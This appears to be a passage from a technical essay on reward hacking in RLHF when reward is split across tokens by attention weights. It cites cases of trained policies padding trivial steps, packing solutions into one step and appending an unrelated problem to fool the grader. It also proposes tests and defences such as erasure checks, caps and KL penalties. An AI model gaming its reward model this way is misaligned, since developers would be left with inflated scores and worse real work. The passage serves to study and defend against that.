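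In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that gave 60% of its weight to the verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the fraction of steps marked correct. The policy learned to break simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. In one example, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If four steps are wrong in both versions, the fraction marked correct rises from 79% to 90%, though the mathematics is no better. Attention shares contain no such fraction for the policy to inflate, but a longer response can still move reward from earlier tokens to later ones.

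The reward in the other failure more closely resembles attention shares. Each correct step received 1 divided by the number of steps, so a fully correct solution always earned a total of 1. The policy still learned to pack entire solutions into a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, because a single step earns a full point while each of ten steps earns a tenth. They add that the reward model typically marked the first part of a packed solution as correct.

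The division can't be the whole explanation for fully correct solutions, since it doesn't change their total. The method also subtracts the average step reward, $\mu$, from each step's reward before summing, so a correct solution with $K$ steps totals $1-K\mu$ before rescaling. If $\mu$ is 0.1, a one-step solution earns 0.9 and a five-step solution earns 0.5. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse when they subtracted a per-step average, and avoided it with a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps.

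ABC would have a similar problem if a developer subtracted the average token reward, $\mu$, from each token's reward. The rewards for a response of $T$ tokens would then add up to $R-T\mu$, so if $\mu$ were positive, the policy would gain by writing less. A fixed total protects against hacking only if later processing doesn't change it.

### How reassuring ABC's results are

Chan and colleagues have a reasonable reply to these worries. ABC does not increase the total reward for a response. They saw no more over-optimisation with ABC than with the sparse reward, and policies trained with ABC earned more reward at almost every distance from the starting policy.

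The fixed total prevents the accumulation that made the summed step rewards fail, but it doesn't correct flaws already in the reward model. If the reward model overrates padding, padding raises the total itself. The fixed total also doesn't prevent a token from taking reward from earlier ones.

The curve of reward against KL divergence is good evidence against a severe form of the second risk. If the policy had spent much of its training learning to attract attention, it would have moved away from its starting point without raising the score, and the curve should have looked worse. The curve is much weaker evidence about whether the policy exploited existing flaws in the reward model, because that same model supplies the reward on the graph, so efficient learning and efficient hacking would produce similar curves.

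The comparison on AlpacaEval is more informative, since the judge that preferred ABC's responses was a separate model. But language model judges can also favour long answers, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The main results for ABC do not include the two policies' response lengths, so verbosity could explain some of the preference. Seeing no hacking in modest training runs is also only limited reassurance, because the policies of Cheng and colleagues looked healthy for 200 steps before they failed.

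Sparse rewards can also be hacked. Yang and colleagues argue that they are harder to hack because each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. But in one of the worst cases in *ScalePRM*, the policy received a single reward for the whole response. It appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and the reward model graded that one instead. Reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps in two of the three versions, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Hacking is therefore an argument against ABC only if ABC makes it worse, and nobody has measured whether it does.

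### A test that holds the score fixed

No published study appears to have checked ABC-trained policies for unusual length, punctuation or repetition. The results of such a check would be useful but hard to interpret, because a policy that adds exclamation marks might be responding to the score or to the attention weights. Telling which would require changing the attention weights without changing the score.

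This is easy because ABC reads the attention weights after the reward model has finished. Researchers could pick a few harmless words, such as "indeed", and confirm that adding or removing them barely affects the score. They would then multiply those words' weights by five in the copy used for credit and rescale the shares to add up to 1. The reward model would still give every response the same score as before.

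| Run | Weight of the chosen words | Change in their frequency if the policy exploits attention |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sparse reward | not used | none |
| PPO with ABC | unchanged | baseline for the other ABC runs |
| PPO with ABC | multiplied by 5 | rises |
| PPO with ABC | divided by 5 | falls |
| PPO with ABC, all scores shifted below zero | multiplied by 5 | falls |
| GRPO on the total reward | multiplied by 5 | none |

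The run with negative scores matters most, because few other explanations would account for a reversal. It should be compared with an ABC run that has the same shift and unchanged weights. The researchers should also try several multipliers, since a policy that responds only to a hundredfold boost would be little cause for concern. If the words become more common, the researchers should then measure whether real attention weights ever differ that much between plausible tokens.

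Testing whether a policy exploits existing flaws requires a different comparison. People would choose between responses from sparse, uniform and ABC policies that had reached the same reward. If they liked ABC's responses less, its extra speed would have come partly from hacking the reward. Comparing response length and repeated phrases would help show how the hacking occurred.

### Which defences address which risk

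Lowering $\beta$ mixes in the terminal reward, which weakens the incentive to attract attention. In the ten-token example with $\beta=0.5$, the attention-drawing token would look better as long as its score stayed above about 3.65, compared with 3.11 at $\beta=1$. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't fix the reward model's existing flaws, because the terminal reward comes from the same model. The correct answers helped Cheng and colleagues because they came from outside the reward model. The closest equivalent in preference training would be fresh human judgements on some of the policy's own responses.

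A cap on each token's share also helps with attention-seeking. If no token in the example could hold more than 20%, and the excess went equally to the other nine, the gain would fall from 0.57 to 0.22. But a cap also limits words that deserve their credit, such as "Canberra", and several words that each draw moderate attention could stay below it. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more structured version. It argues that very fine credit can amplify noise and local quirks of the reward model, so it first divides the score among sentences and then makes limited adjustments within each one. With a fixed budget for each sentence, a word could take reward only from other words in the same sentence. However, the budgets depend on the finished response, so later sentences could still change what earlier ones receive. The paper reports steadier training, but that doesn't by itself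 show resistance to hacking.

Stopping gradients has no effect in ordinary ABC because no gradient flows from the policy's loss into the reward model. It matters when the source of the credit is also being trained, as in *S2T-RLHF*, where a small network that sets the token shares learns alongside the policy. Blocking gradients through policy attention would likewise stop the optimiser from directly adjusting the attention weights to increase credit, but the attention would still change as the policy learned.

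Masking known attention sinks removes the most obvious targets. The policy could find others, so it would be sensible to rebuild the list of sinks from the policy's own responses during training.

Erasure can find new targets without a predefined list. Every few hundred steps, a developer could sample some responses, remove the tokens with the largest attention shares and rescore the text. If a token takes a lot of reward, has little effect on the score and becomes more common during training, the policy is likely to be exploiting it. This check is probably the most useful defence against attention-seeking, and testing 100 responses with five erased tokens each takes only 600 forward passes. It can't detect existing flaws in the reward model, because removing padding that the model overrates would lower the score, just as removing useful text would.

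The usual defence against those flaws is the KL penalty. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty reduces hacking significantly but also restricts what the policy can learn. In the length test by Beigi and colleagues, it shortened the average response only from 341 to 261 tokens. Their method trains a classifier on the reward model's internal vectors to recognise responses that exploit the model, and multiplies the reward by a factor near zero when the classifier finds one. This cut the average to 157 tokens and raised the overlap with reference summaries to 25.0.

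A developer could apply the same factor to the score before ABC splits it, but would first have to account for the score's arbitrary zero point. Multiplying a score of −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, so an exploitative response with a negative score would get a higher reward than before.
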